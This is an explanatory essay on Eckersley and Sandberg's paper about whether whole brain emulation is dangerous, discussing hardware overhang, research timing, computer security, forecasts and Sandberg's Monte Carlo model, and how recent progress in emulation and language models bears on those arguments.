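# "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" (2013): Eckersley and Sandberg on timing, spare hardware and computer security

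## What the paper asked and what it forecast

Whole brain emulation is a hypothetical technology in which researchers would scan a particular brain in fine detail and use the scan to build software that behaves as that brain would, for the same reasons. Nobody has done this with a human brain or knows whether it is possible. Eckersley and Sandberg (2014), in *Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, asked whether the technology would have predictable features that might make it catastrophic, and whether any policy could make it safer. They concluded that the danger probably depends on the order in which the necessary research advances occur, and that it also seems to depend on whether attackers or defenders have the advantage in computer security.

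Peter Eckersley was Chief Computer Scientist of the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), an American digital-rights group, and helped create Let's Encrypt, which issues the certificates websites need for secure connections, according to EFF's memorial page, *Peter Eckersley*. Anders Sandberg worked at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute and had already co-written a technical roadmap for brain emulation.

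Citations of "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" give different years. Eckersley and Sandberg submitted the paper on July 31, 2013, the Journal of Artificial General Intelligence accepted it on December 31, and it went online on April 25, 2014, in an issue dated December 2013. Sandberg's institute therefore lists it as Eckersley and Sandberg (2013), while the journal's copyright line has 2014. Randal Koene and Diana Deca edited the special issue, *Brain Emulation and Connectomics* (2013). Its eight articles included one on the prospects of emulation within fifty years, one on the bottlenecks that might delay it and one on the legal personhood of emulated people.

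Five years earlier, Sandberg and the philosopher Nick Bostrom had set out what the technology would require in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), drawing on a workshop held in Oxford in May 2007. The workshop participants left social and economic consequences for another occasion. Sandberg and Bostrom remarked only that the economic impact of copyable brains "could be immense" and that even an unlikely event of that size deserved study.

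### From a brain to a running program

The word "emulation" comes from computing, where one machine can run another machine's programs by imitating its low-level operations. Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish it from simulation, and they put the difference formally. Take a system with an internal state x(t), which changes by a rule f as inputs I arrive, and which shows the outside world only an output O(t):

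x(t+1) = f(I, x(t)),  O(t) = g(x(t))

A second system, with state X and rule F, simulates the first if the same inputs and nearly the same starting state lead to the same outputs, within some tolerance. It emulates the first only if F and f are the same rule, apart from a one-to-one relabelling of the states. A system that produced the brain's outputs by a different method would therefore be a simulation of the brain but not an emulation.

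The definition would rule out brains if applied strictly, because even three neurons can form a chaotic system, in which tiny initial differences grow until two copies no longer match. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, under which the model's errors need only be smaller than the noise a living brain already copes with. The copy might then behave differently from the original, but only in ways the original could have behaved.

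Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025), in *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025*, keep this distinction and illustrate it with a language model that has learned from one person's diary. The model may imitate the diarist's style and opinions very well. But the diary holds far less information than the brain that produced it, so when the model is asked about a childhood memory the diary never mentions, its answer will most likely be plausible but invented. An emulation of the diarist would find the memory or report that there was none.

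An emulation needs enough computing power, a sufficiently detailed scan of a brain, and enough neuroscience to turn the scan into a running model. Sandberg and Bostrom mainly had in mind a scan that destroys the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into very thin sections and image each one with something like an electron microscope. The thinnest nerve fibres are about 50 nanometres across or less, so the workshop's consensus was that the images must resolve about 5 nanometres within a section, with sections 50 nanometres thick. Software would then trace the cells, find the synapses (the contacts where neurons signal to one another) and estimate how each part behaves. A computer would have to hold the whole model in memory and run it at a useful speed, along with a simulated body and an environment.

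Emulation mostly requires knowing how a piece of brain is organised and how it responds to signals, which Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish from knowing why it is organised that way. If some rhythm of neural activity binds a person's perceptions together, and the rhythm arises from the properties of individual cells, then a correct model of the cells will produce the rhythm whether or not anyone has noticed it. One could therefore in principle run a mind without a theory of minds, though they concede that in practice researchers need some higher-level understanding to know which data to collect and to test whether the model works.

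The roadmap lists eleven levels of detail at which a brain could be emulated, from abstract modules of information processing down to quantum interactions between molecules. Finer levels require more computing power, while coarser ones require more understanding, because a modeller has to know what the omitted details contribute. Most workshop participants expected emulation to succeed at a level somewhere between networks of individually firing neurons and models that also track the chemistry inside cells. Emulation assumes that below some level the details stop mattering, as the exact current in a circuit does not matter to the logic of a program. Sandberg and Bostrom call this scale separation and accept that emulation would be infeasible without it.

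The three requirements need not arrive together. Sandberg (2014), in *Monte Carlo model of brain emulation development*, a working paper from the same period, treats each as having its own uncertain date, with the earliest emulation on the last of them:

T(emulation) = max( T(hardware), T(scanning), T(neuroscience) )

The hardware date also depends on money, because some project must be able to afford the computers. The last requirement to be met is the limiting technology, and much of the argument about danger depends on which one it is.

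### Why a copyable mind would matter

A skilled person takes decades to raise and train and can do only one job at a time, whereas a skilled emulation would be a file. Its owner, or the emulation itself, could make as many copies as there were computers to run them, and could run them faster than a biological brain if the hardware allowed. Sandberg calls this "copyable human capital". The idea doesn't depend on whether emulations are conscious. The roadmap's success criteria have separate levels for an emulation that can fill a human job, one that has experiences, and one that counts as the same person as the original. The ability to do the job is what matters for economics and power.

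Eckersley explained the shift in power in a talk with a research analyst, which the grant-maker Open Philanthropy wrote up as *A conversation with Peter Eckersley, May 27, 2015* (2015). He argued that money alone does not give a person power today, because a billionaire who leads badly will probably build a bad organisation, while someone of modest means who manages people well can sometimes go far. An emulation would avoid much of this limit because its copies would all share its goals and need less managing, so a thousandfold increase in resources could give it a thousandfold increase in capacity.

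Eckersley's list of dangers follows from this. A person with a dangerous personality might gain power through emulation. Rival groups of emulations might fear one another and see an advantage in striking first. Competition might also favour emulations that work without rest, are aggressive, or copy themselves as often as they can, until one type owned everything without any violence. The argument assumes that copies share a goal. Copies that lead separate lives may come to want different things, and the more they do, the weaker the argument becomes.

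Emulation is one of two routes to software with human-level abilities. The other is de novo AI, which engineers design or train from scratch without copying a brain. The essay *Slowing Moore's Law* contrasts emulation with "de novo AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Today's language models are de novo AI, since they learn from what people have written, as the diary model does, and nobody has copied their inner workings from a brain.

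For both routes, it matters how much suitable hardware already exists when the software first works. In *Hardware overhang* (2018), AI Impacts uses the title phrase for a situation in which enough hardware already exists to run many powerful AI systems. If the first emulation needs the largest supercomputer in the world, the second must wait for another such machine, and everyone else has time to adjust. If a rack of ordinary servers is enough, thousands of copies could be at work soon after the first. The spare hardware could instead make each emulation faster, up to the point where the computation can't be divided among more processors.

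How much spare computing power exists when emulation first works depends on which requirement is met last. There will be little if computing power itself comes last, but if scanning or neuroscience does, computers may have been improving for years beyond what emulation needs.

### The claims, and how firmly the authors hold them

Eckersley and Sandberg hedge nearly every sentence of their abstract, and the hedges differ in strength.

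| Claim | The authors' confidence | Kind of claim |
|---|---|---|
| Emulation could appear during the next century | A "non-zero chance" | Forecast |
| The danger depends on the order of the preceding research | "Probably" | General judgement |
| Emulation is safer if it comes sooner | It "appears safer", "broadly speaking" | Conditional on timing |
| Scanning brains before fully understanding them is safer | It "may" be; "weaker and more scenario-dependent" | Conditional on the order of research |
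| Emulation is comparatively safe if owners can keep control of their computing power, and more likely to destabilise geopolitics if thieves can easily take it | The link seems strong | Conditional on security |
| Openness makes emulation safer if the computers that run it can be kept secure, and may make it more dangerous if they cannot | "Appears" for the first half, "may" for the second | Conditional on security |
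| Those computers may prove securable, so open research would be good policy | "Some arguments" suggest it; "tentatively" | Forecast and recommendation |

Only the first and last rows are forecasts, and the first is very weak. It claims only a non-zero chance, which could be one in a million, so a century without emulation would not refute it. Eckersley was no bolder in 2015, when he called emulation "an extremely speculative technology" that might be worth considering because the stakes were high.

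The abstract of "Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?" gives no date for emulation beyond this century and contains no forecast of whether it will arrive before or after de novo AI. The claim that emulation would be safer sooner does not mean that it is expected soon. More recent expert opinion, collected in *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025), leans toward the view that emulations, if they ever come, will probably come in the distant future, after AGI, or both. One respondent pointed to large projects that had missed their goals, including part of Europe's Human Brain Project. In the same forecasts, AI could itself speed up emulation.

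The only reason given for the claim that sooner is safer is that slower processors would make the impact more gradual. The claim is about early versus late emulation, not about whether a world with emulation is safer than one without it.

Eckersley and Sandberg favour scanning first because it would enlarge the initial population of emulations. Presumably, scans of many people could accumulate while neuroscience caught up, so the first emulations would be a varied group. Sandberg's working paper supports this reading. In it he warns that if scanning is the last technology to arrive, a few brains may serve as templates for many emulations. Variety would make it harder for one person's copies to dominate. But if neuroscience comes last, the breakthrough can be sudden, and computers will have kept improving in the meantime, which the preference for early emulation was meant to avoid. The advice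 to scan first can therefore conflict with the advice to develop emulation early, and the authors had good reason to call it weaker.

The roadmap's authors hoped that researchers could deduce how neurons behave from a sufficiently good scan, and they listed a demonstration of this as a milestone. More recently, Zanichelli and colleagues report that inferring function from structure is still an unsolved problem, and they count recordings of living brain activity among the core requirements. A scan made before researchers know which molecules matter might turn out, decades later, to have missed them, in which case early scanning would add to the stock of stored scans but not to the number of emulations.

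Eckersley and Sandberg use "economic property rights in CPU cycles" to mean an owner's practical ability to decide what runs on a computer and to keep others from using it. A law against hacking does not secure the right if hackers usually succeed. Processor time is to an emulation roughly what food, housing and offspring are to a person, so an emulation that could steal it could multiply by depriving others of it.

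The advice about openness also depends on computer security. Eckersley and Sandberg tentatively favour developing emulation by open scientific methods, with free and open-source software, because they see some arguments that the computers running emulations can be kept secure. They present this only as a possibility, which limits the strength of their recommendation. If insecurity is "deep and unavoidable", their reasoning suggests that publishing the methods and code may make matters worse. Unlike the claims about emulations, the premise about security concerns machines that already exist, so evidence about it can emerge long before anyone emulates a brain.

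## Should emulation come early? The main views

### Slow computers as a brake

Eckersley and Sandberg based their case for early emulation on the slower processors it would run on. Simulating one second of life with a given brain model takes roughly the same number of calculations whenever it is done, but the price of a calculation has fallen for decades. An early emulation would therefore be expensive and might think no faster than a person, so employers, courts and governments would have years to see what emulations do and respond.

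If researchers instead took twenty years longer, and the price of computing halved every two years, there would be ten halvings. The same budget would then run 1,024 times as many emulations when the method first worked, or a smaller number much faster.

The argument assumes that hardware keeps improving while emulation is delayed. In his 2015 conversation with Open Philanthropy, Eckersley acknowledged that Moore's law, the long trend towards denser and cheaper chips, could end before neuroscience is advanced enough for emulation. Delay would then add little to an emulation's speed, and the only reason left to hurry would be the growing number of computers. But he doubted that progress would stop for good. The human brain is small and uses much less power than silicon does, which he took as some evidence that engineers would find other ways to improve hardware.

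Hurrying also helps only if someone can bring emulation forward without bringing faster chips forward too. Eckersley suggested promoting "emulation-oriented neuroscience research" to reduce the risks of AGI. The only reason given in the notes of the conversation is that an earlier emulation would run more slowly. That is a reason to expect less trouble from emulations, but it doesn't directly bear on de novo AI. Applying it to de novo AI requires the further assumption that people would handle de novo AI better if emulations already existed.

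Critics of the "sooner is safer" argument can reply that an earlier arrival leaves less time to prepare. If emulation comes in 2040 instead of 2060, governments lose twenty years of preparation but gain some years of slower change after it arrives. Those later years are probably worth more, since legislators rarely act on a technology they have never seen, though nobody has tried to measure the tradeoff.

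Emulation might also arrive with little warning. A contributor to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (2014), an online discussion of Nick Bostrom's book on routes to superhuman intelligence, compared developing it to stealing an advanced civilisation's inventions from a locked room. A thief's lock-picking could improve steadily for years and yield nothing until the door opened, when all the inventions would become available at once. If emulation is like that, expensive hardware may be the only thing that prevents a sudden scientific success from causing sudden social upheaval, which strengthens Eckersley and Sandberg's case.

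### Emulations as builders of safe AI

Anna Salamon and Carl Shulman had already argued in 2011 that emulations could make de novo AI safer, in a conference talk titled *Whole Brain Emulation, as a platform for creating safe AGI*. MIRI (2014), the research institute where both worked when it was called the Singularity Institute, later released the talk. Salamon said that emulation "is not a stable state" because, if human researchers can design AGI, emulated researchers can design it faster. A world with emulations will therefore eventually have AGI as well, unless research somehow stops. Salamon and Shulman asked whether going through a period of emulation first makes a good outcome more likely, and Salamon thought it probably does.

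Her main reason was that emulations would be relatively well understood. They would start with human values, and people could use what psychologists already know to work out in advance how to select and organise the emulations. Operators could test an emulation, restore it from a saved copy, test it again and then give it a narrow role in a larger system of checks, none of which they could do with a human employee. Emulated researchers would also speed up as their computers did, so the AI programs they studied would not seem to them to get faster.

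Salamon uses the nuclear arms race as an example. The United States built a bomb about four years before any other country. If the researchers on a project with a similar lead were emulations running a thousand times faster than people, they would have four thousand years of subjective time to design safety measures before a rival caught up.

The example depends on the abundant hardware that Eckersley and Sandberg wanted to avoid. If emulation came early and ran at human speed, as they preferred, the four-year lead would still be four years. Both arguments favour emulation before AGI, but they differ on how fast emulations should run. Salamon and Shulman's argument also depends on the leading project being careful. A reckless leader with a thousandfold speed advantage would be worse than a slow one, and Salamon herself noted that a "Big Brother" could use saved copies to keep people's goals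 from changing.

The idea had strong support among the people who discussed it. In *Can Whole Brain Emulation help us build safe AGI?*, Salamon reported an informal poll at a 2009 workshop in which the vast majority of participants thought emulation would allow a safer transition to AGI. They had chosen to attend a meeting on such subjects, so the poll shows little beyond opinion in a small community. More recently, *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?*, an online dialogue about a proposal by the researcher David Dalrymple, presented emulation as a way to run safety researchers faster, a third option besides slowing AI down and making the researchers more productive.

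A 2026 memo on the forum LessWrong, *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition*, disputes the premise that an emulated person would be easier to trust. Common drugs, poor sleep and small genetic differences alter how people think and feel, so an emulation with slightly wrong rules for learning could drift away from the original's personality. According to the memo, it is quite possible that the result would be someone "effectively drunk or insane". Engineers can also inspect the inner workings of a language model more easily and will have spent far more effort testing it. This is a good objection to relying on the first emulations, though it would be much weaker if researchers could compare an emulation with the living person over months, which they could not do if the scan destroyed the brain.

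### Copying a brain and designing a mind

The plan to have emulations build safe AI works only if emulation comes first. The economist Robin Hanson argued in the magazine Extropy (1994) that it might. The brain is one of the most complex systems anyone has studied, he reasoned, so designing an equally capable mind from scratch could be among the hardest engineering problems. Computers might match the brain's processing power long before anyone knew how to program them to think. In the meantime, neuroscientists might learn to model small units such as synapses and cells well enough to emulate a brain, while knowing little about how the whole is organised.

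Hanson compared this to "porting" software, or moving a program to a new kind of machine. A programmer who knows a program's language can port the program without understanding what it does. Writing a new program with the same abilities is much harder.

He expected a sharp transition once emulations became profitable, but he also described limits on its speed. Their numbers could grow only as fast as people could arrange loans, build the machines and find work for the new emulations. At first, running emulations much faster than their human colleagues might not be worth the extra cost. These limits would matter more if hardware were expensive, as Eckersley and Sandberg argued.

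Hanson later defended the forecast by comparing minds to cities, languages and legal codes. Such systems have adjusted to one another in many small ways, and replacing one from scratch means reinventing all those adjustments. The economy has adapted in great detail to human minds, so Hanson expected any new kind of mind that could inherit all that detail to have a strong advantage.

Hanson backed this view with an even-odds bet against Joshua Fox. The bet will be settled when non-biological general intelligence of at least human level first controls more computing power than ordinary human brains do, counting brains as computers. Hanson wins if emulations control most of that non-biological computing power, and Fox wins otherwise. The stake is whatever $3,000 invested in funds that track the American stock market is worth by then. For borderline cases, they agreed on a scale that runs from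 an emulation of one brain's specific cell connections to the general algorithms that typically appear in AI journals. The winner depends on which end the technology is closer to.

Hanson also has a bet with Matthew Barnett on whether emulations will come before de novo AGI. Barnett posted the question on the forecasting site Metaculus as *Will Robin Hanson win his bet against Matthew Barnett*. In autumn 2024 the question was still open, and the 71 forecasters gave Hanson a 3% chance.

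AI researchers had doubted his side much earlier. *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* reports a survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, who asked which research approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. People could choose more than one. Among participants at AGI conferences, 46% chose whole brain emulation, but no respondent from the hundred most-cited authors in AI did.

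Hanson's argument turned out to be weak because it considered only two options, copying a mind or designing one. Engineers trained language models on enormous amounts of human writing without having to work out how the models should think, and they still understand only part of what the models learned. Copying a brain was supposed to have the advantage of not requiring that understanding, but training didn't require it either. Training also let the models absorb much of the accumulated human detail that Hanson expected only emulations to inherit. Meanwhile, modelling the brain's small units well enough, which looked like the easier part of his plan, has proved hard even for a worm.

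### Half-copied brains

Salamon was least certain about whether anyone could make emulation come first. She thought that hardware was hard to influence and that neuroscience was the most likely bottleneck, so neuroscience was the natural place to spend extra money. But better hardware, imaging and neuroscience also speed up brain-like AI, and she did not know whether a funder would help emulation or brain-like AI more.

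The argument against pursuing emulation at all starts from the claim that researchers are unlikely to achieve whole emulation in one leap. Small brains are easier to scan than large ones, and the fast electrical signals between neurons are easier to model than the slow chemical changes by which neurons learn. So for many years the field would have only partial brain emulations, software that captures some of the brain's useful mechanisms without reproducing a whole person.

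AI companies could use these mechanisms without waiting for the rest. If neuroscientists discovered how the cortex learns from so few examples, engineers could immediately build the same method into a de novo system. The system would gain some of the brain's power without gaining human values. On this view, emulation research does harm at every stage except the last, and a project is much more likely to stall partway than to finish.

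Using machine learning to fill the gaps could make matters worse. A team that can model neurons' quick responses but not their slow changes might train an artificial network to supply the rest. The result might behave like a person for thirty seconds, then grow steadily stranger over the following hours. Training a component to be useful is easier than making it work as the human original did, so the team would have a capable AI that is less clearly human.

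A project could try to keep its discoveries secret until it had a complete emulation, but it would need many specialists for many years, and some would leave for other jobs. A better defence is that some kinds of research are safer than others. A connectome, the map of a brain's neurons and their connections, may be needed for emulation without revealing how the brain learns.

Neuroscience has contributed rather little to recent AI, which also counts against the fear. The LessWrong memo estimates that investing $100 million in emulation before AGI would bring AGI forward by only about a day. Opponents of the research can answer that AI companies have taken little from brain emulation because it has produced little they could use. If so, the danger would grow as emulation came closer to working, and an estimate based on past experience would miss the increase. For the same reason, small projects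 at today's level of knowledge should do little harm.

### Too late to matter

The memo's author also opposes large investments in emulation, but mainly because he thinks they would achieve too little. He expects AGI within twenty years, and probably within five to ten, and considers it very unlikely that anyone will have scanned a human brain by then. AGI could design the experiments and trace the neurons in the images, but much of the remaining work is physical. Laboratory neurons take one to three months to mature before experiments can begin. Researchers would want to test the whole method on mice before destroying a human brain, and the human tissue would need several weeks of chemical preparation. By his estimate, all this would take about six months if everything worked the first time, but more likely over a year.

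By then, emulations would have to compete with AI that was at least as capable as people and, on the memo's figures, far cheaper to run. The author therefore sees a use for emulations only if they offer something specifically human and governments have halted further AI development long enough for researchers to finish them.

He estimates the value of extra funding in that case with a simple model. Suppose that a worldwide halt has a constant chance h of collapsing each month, that emulations take T months to build, and that extra funding saves Δ months. The funding makes a difference only if the halt lasts long enough for the faster project but not for the slower one. For small Δ, the chance of this is approximately

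V = h × Δ × e^(−hT)

This is largest when h = 1/T, that is, when the expected length of the halt equals the building time, because a very stable halt would leave time for emulation anyway and a very fragile one would end before either project finished. The author assumes that emulation takes 12 months and that spending $100 million in advance would save 0.3 months, so V is at most about 0.9%. He lowers this to 0.3% because the halt is unlikely to have the ideal length. He then assumes a 1% chance of a world in which emulations are useful and governments agree on a halt, and that having emulations in time would cut the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points. Multiplying the three figures, he finds that the spending would reduce the risk by about three in a million.

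Most of the inputs are guesses. If the chance of a useful halt were 10%, the benefit would be ten times as large. The conclusion also assumes that the field stays small, and Zanichelli and colleagues count fewer than 500 people working on brain emulation worldwide. According to the memo, spending on the scale of AI investment could change the dates. Robert McIntyre, who works on brain preservation at the company Nectome, argued in 2023 that uploading a human brain might be possible within five years and that scanning it could cost less than $100 million. Three years later, no one has produced a complete connectome of even a mouse.

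### De novo AI took the lead

McIntyre was speaking at a workshop in Oxford on May 22 and 23, 2023. Sandberg chaired it with Allison Duettmann, president of the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies. According to the Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop* (2023), people in the field had usually assumed that emulation was a long way off and been very unsure about AGI. Many had since come to expect AGI much sooner, and some wondered whether a deliberate push could still produce human-derived software in time to make AI safer. The organisers thought this could work only if AGI was not extremely close, concerted effort could greatly speed up emulation, and the hurry did not create other risks or ethical problems.

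The thirty or so invited researchers did not settle whether emulation should come early. Sandberg titled his talk "Match Made in Heaven, Tortoise vs. Hare Race, or Too Little, Too Late?" Some participants hoped that emulations would help people oversee AI, while others worried that understanding human cognition would speed AI up. Lisa Thiergart, who worked on AI safety, had cut her estimate of the time until dangerous AI from ten years to five and wanted the field to consider keeping some technical findings confidential. The participants voted to give $3,000 to the most popular project, a survey of methods for imaging brain tissue, and $2,000 to a plan to find and emulate the simplest suitable set of neurons.

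In 2013 Eckersley and Sandberg wanted emulation to come while computers were still slow. Ten years later, participants at the workshop considered hurrying for a different reason, which was that AI might otherwise arrive first. In that race, fast emulations would be more useful than slow ones.

De novo AI has since moved much further ahead of emulation. At the end of 2026, language models often complete software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more, and they have solved some of the best-known open problems in mathematics. According to the LessWrong memo, the most advanced simulation of a whole animal is BAAIWorm, a model of the roundworm *C. elegans*. It reproduces the worm's basic movements, but its connections have fixed strengths, so it cannot learn, and it does not copy any individual worm. Biologists have had the worm's connectome for nearly forty years and completed the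 adult fruit fly's in 2024. Early simulations of particular fly circuits look promising, but nobody has emulated a whole fly.

By October 2025, forecasters answering Metaculus' *When will the human brain first be successfully emulated in full?* (2019) and its companion questions gave emulation a 1% chance of being the first successful route to human-level digital intelligence.

This is strong evidence against Hanson's forecast, even though neither bet has been settled. It also leaves little scope for Salamon and Shulman's plan, because emulations cannot prepare the world for AI that people already use. They might still help with later, more powerful systems if they came soon enough. De novo AI advanced rapidly without the partial emulations that some feared, but its progress gives little evidence of what a nearly complete brain model would add.

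Eckersley and Sandberg's claim about timing is harder to test because emulation has not arrived, so nobody has seen whether slow processors would soften its effects. Because AI is ahead, an emulation that appeared now would join a world already full of capable software, where a few slow and expensive copies might make little difference, good or bad. Salamon mentioned in 2011 that a partially controlled AGI might itself produce emulation. Emulation would then come late and run on computers that companies had built for AI, and by Eckersley and Sandberg's reasoning its effects would be much less gradual.

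## How much computing power would be waiting

Sandberg measured spare hardware as "overshoot", the number of emulations that a million dollars of computing could run in real time when emulation first works. He chose a million dollars because an emulation at roughly that price would begin to compete with human workers.

Suppose an emulation needs C calculations per second and a dollar buys M(t) of them at time t. A project with budget B can first afford an emulation when M(t) × B = C. If computing power is the last requirement, emulation begins on that date, and

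overshoot = $1,000,000 / B

Sandberg considered budgets from a million to a billion dollars, so overshoot in these cases lies between 0.001 and 1. The first project can barely run one emulation, and a second would cost as much as the first. If scanning or neuroscience comes last, computers go on improving in the meantime, and

overshoot = ($1,000,000 / B) × M(T) / M(T(hardware))

where T is the date emulation finally arrives. A thousandfold improvement during the wait would turn a billion-dollar emulation into a million-dollar one.

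### Sandberg's model

In 2014 Sandberg built a Monte Carlo model, which draws each uncertain quantity at random and repeats the calculation, in this case 100,000 times. Each run first draws the level of detail an emulation needs, which determines the computing power required. The draws are centred on the level the 2007 workshop had favoured, the detailed electrical behaviour of cells. The run then draws a budget between a million and a billion dollars, with each tenfold range equally likely. For the price of computing, Sandberg fitted S-shaped curves, in which progress eventually levels off, to random samples of historical data from Koh and Magee. The hardware date is the first year in which the budget can buy enough computing power.

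There is less evidence for the other two dates. Sandberg assumed that serious work on scanning whole brains would start within the next thirty years and then take about ten years, like the Human Genome Project, with a standard deviation of ten. He had neuroscience start on the same date but gave it a standard deviation of thirty years, because he saw no good way to estimate how long such an open-ended problem would take. Researchers would learn which past projects it resembled too late for the comparison to help. In each run, emulation arrives on the latest of the three dates.

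In the runs where emulation arrives, the median date is 2064, and 2.4% of arrivals come before 2040. When hardware is not the last requirement to be met, overshoot is most often below 1,000, but it reaches several billion in the top quarter of cases and 10^16 in the top tenth. The most extreme values come from runs in which the brain is unexpectedly simple and the breakthrough comes after computers have improved enormously. Sandberg was unsure how plausible they were.

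He also tried older hardware data from the economist William Nordhaus, and a version in which computing improves exponentially without levelling off.

| Hardware assumption | Median arrival | Middle half of arrivals | Last requirement to be met | Runs in which hardware never suffices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S-curve, Koh and Magee data | 2064 | 2053–2080 | Hardware 56%, neuroscience 35%, scanning 8% | 20% |
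| S-curve, Nordhaus data | 2059 | 2047–2074 | Neuroscience 51%, hardware 32%, scanning 17% | 51% |
| Exponential growth | 2115 | 2101–2129 | Usually hardware | None |

The exponential version gives the latest dates because its curves follow the slow long-term trend and miss the faster progress after 2000.

The medians leave out the runs in which emulation never arrives. When those are included, the date by which emulation has an even chance of existing moves to between 2064 and 2080 on the first dataset. The second dataset gives no such date, because emulation never arrives in just over half its runs. Changing the dataset also changes the most likely bottleneck from hardware to neuroscience, so the model is a poor guide to which requirement will be met last. It does show clearly how much the size of the overhang depends on the answer. Sandberg advised taking the model's predictions "with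 a great deal of salt", since they mostly combine his own guesses.

### What is missing today

Sandberg expected plenty of warning if hardware came last, because emulations of small animals would already work while computers were still too weak for a human brain. But hardware came first for the roundworm *C. elegans*, which has about 300 neurons. Max Schons, in *Building Brains on a Computer* (2026), estimates that a single chip from the 1980s could run about 2,000 simple model neurons. Computers have therefore been powerful enough for a simple model of the worm for some forty years, but nobody has emulated it.

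Researchers lack the measurements needed to determine how each model neuron should behave. The best recordings of a worm held still cover about half its neurons for a few minutes. When the worm can crawl, they cover less than a third. A crawling worm swings its head too fast and bends its body into too many shapes for current software to keep track of the cells.

Zanichelli and colleagues found the same shortage in larger animals, and concluded that models "remain severely data-constrained". Very few datasets include both the wiring and the activity of the same individual. Recording more activity would not be enough, because many model settings can reproduce the same recording. To tell these settings apart, experimenters have to stimulate particular neurons and see how the others respond.

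Fruit fly emulation is further along. According to Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026), Eon Systems showed a model of 139,255 fly neurons in March 2026 that made a simulated body walk and groom itself. In September researchers released a map of 166,700 neurons from a male fly's central nervous system. The Eon model cannot form memories because it has no rules for how connections change with experience. Faster hardware would not fix this, since a single modern graphics processor (GPU) can already simulate a nervous system of this size.

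In 2024, a team at Fudan University in China used 14,000 GPUs to simulate 86 billion neurons, about as many as a human brain has. The model ran at 1/120 of real speed, so five minutes of brain activity took about ten hours. The researchers gave each neuron an average of 600 synapses, a fifth to a tenth of the real number. They had to guess the wiring from an MRI scan, which cannot show individual cells, so the model does not copy the connections of any particular brain.

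The importance of data was apparent in 2013. *The prospects of whole brain emulation within the next half-century* (Eth, Foust and Whale, 2013), published in the same journal issue as Eckersley and Sandberg's paper, concluded that emulation would most likely exist by 2063. One of its two greatest uncertainties was whether engineers could build tiny probes to collect data inside living brains.

Schons estimates that the first human emulation could arrive by the late 2040s and cost tens of billions of dollars. That date is earlier than three-quarters of the arrival dates in Sandberg's main model, but Schons calls his budgets and timelines optimistic. They also depend on first emulating an animal with fewer than a million neurons, which he thinks could take three to eight years. He says the human date could slip by twenty to fifty years.

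Schons also has something less ambitious in mind than Eckersley and Sandberg did. He expects the first human model to combine data from many brains, without any particular person's memories or personality. A copy of an individual would come later, if at all. A new Stanford project has a similar limitation. Its scientists plan to spend five years collecting data to train a "digital twin" of the human brain, and The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports doubts that it is feasible or useful. A model trained to match brain data might also be only a simulation rather than an emulation.

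### What a million dollars buys

The LessWrong memo estimates that one real-time human emulation would need 10,000 to 40,000 H100-equivalents. The H100 is an AI chip that Nvidia introduced in 2022. Schons's figure of 20,000 GPUs for a simple model is within that range. The research group Epoch AI lists a data center built for Anthropic and Amazon as equivalent to about 700,000 H100s, at a capital cost of $35 billion, or $50,000 per H100-equivalent.

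At this price, the computers for one emulation would cost $500 million to $2 billion, and a million dollars would buy 0.0005 to 0.002 of an emulation. The data center, the largest on Epoch AI's list, could run 17 to 70 emulations. Judging by the center's total power capacity, each would use 16 to 63 megawatts, while a living brain uses about 20 watts. Sandberg's model leaves out energy costs, which would also limit early emulations.

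An emulation that arrived now could therefore not be copied cheaply. But a billion dollars, the largest budget Sandberg considered, is already roughly enough to pay for the computers. If the memo is right about the detail required, hardware is nearly good enough decades before anyone expects the scans and the neuroscience to be ready. The cases in which hardware comes last would then be unlikely, although they made up 56% of arrivals in Sandberg's main model.

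The 2008 roadmap's estimates for a human brain ran from 10^15 to 10^30 calculations per second, and nobody has yet narrowed that range by finding out which biological details matter. If an emulation had to track the behaviour of individual proteins, computing power could still be the last required technology to arrive. The memo assumes efficient software that updates a synapse only when a signal reaches it, an approach that is uncommon in brain simulation today.

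The size of the overhang built up during a delay would depend on which computing resource limits emulation most. Zanichelli and colleagues report that every two years, processing speed has roughly tripled, while the speed at which chips can read from memory has grown by a factor of only 1.6. Japan's Earth Simulator, a supercomputer from 2004, had 10 terabytes of memory. Twenty years later, the American machine El Capitan had 540 times as much memory and 42,400 times the processing power. Large brain models run short of memory and fast links between chips before they run short of processing power, and the memo's chip count is based mainly on memory.

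The table below starts from today's 0.0005 to 0.002 emulations per million dollars and continues each trend for another twenty years.

| Trend | Growth in twenty years | Emulations per $1 million |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of reading from memory | 110 times | 0.06–0.2 |
| Total memory of leading supercomputers | 540 times | 0.3–1.1 |
| Processing speed | 59,000 times | 30–120 |

The first two rows are better guides than the third. Even they may be too high, because the trends measure performance rather than performance per dollar. On this evidence, the hardware for an emulation in the late 2040s might cost anywhere from one million to some tens of millions of dollars. Eckersley and Sandberg were right that delay builds an overhang, but slow progress in memory would keep it far below the billions of copies in the tail of Sandberg's model.

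Spare hardware might not make each emulation much faster either. All the chips running a brain model have to exchange signals after every tenth of a millisecond of simulated time, which would probably limit an emulation to about five times human speed, according to the memo. More hardware would mostly mean more emulations. Running researchers a thousand times faster than people, as in Salamon's example, would require a different kind of computer.

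### Would early scanning produce more emulations?

Eckersley and Sandberg preferred scanning to come before full understanding because the first population of emulations would then be larger. Research is proceeding in that order. Since the first worm connectome in 1986, researchers have mapped the complete wiring of nine more worms and two fruit flies, according to Schons. The cost per neuron has fallen from about $16,500 to about $100 in small animals. In 2023 a Wellcome Trust report estimated that mapping a mouse brain could take 17 years and that human checking alone would cost $7 billion to $21 billion. Google has since released software that reduces the checking about eightyfold, and Schons now thinks the whole map could take about five years and $100 million.

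Recording has much further to go than mapping. Researchers can record a million of a mouse's 70 million neurons about 20 times a second. That gives about 20 million measurements a second, while Schons estimates that a whole human brain would require 17.2 trillion. Zanichelli and colleagues expect recording to lag behind mapping for the foreseeable future.

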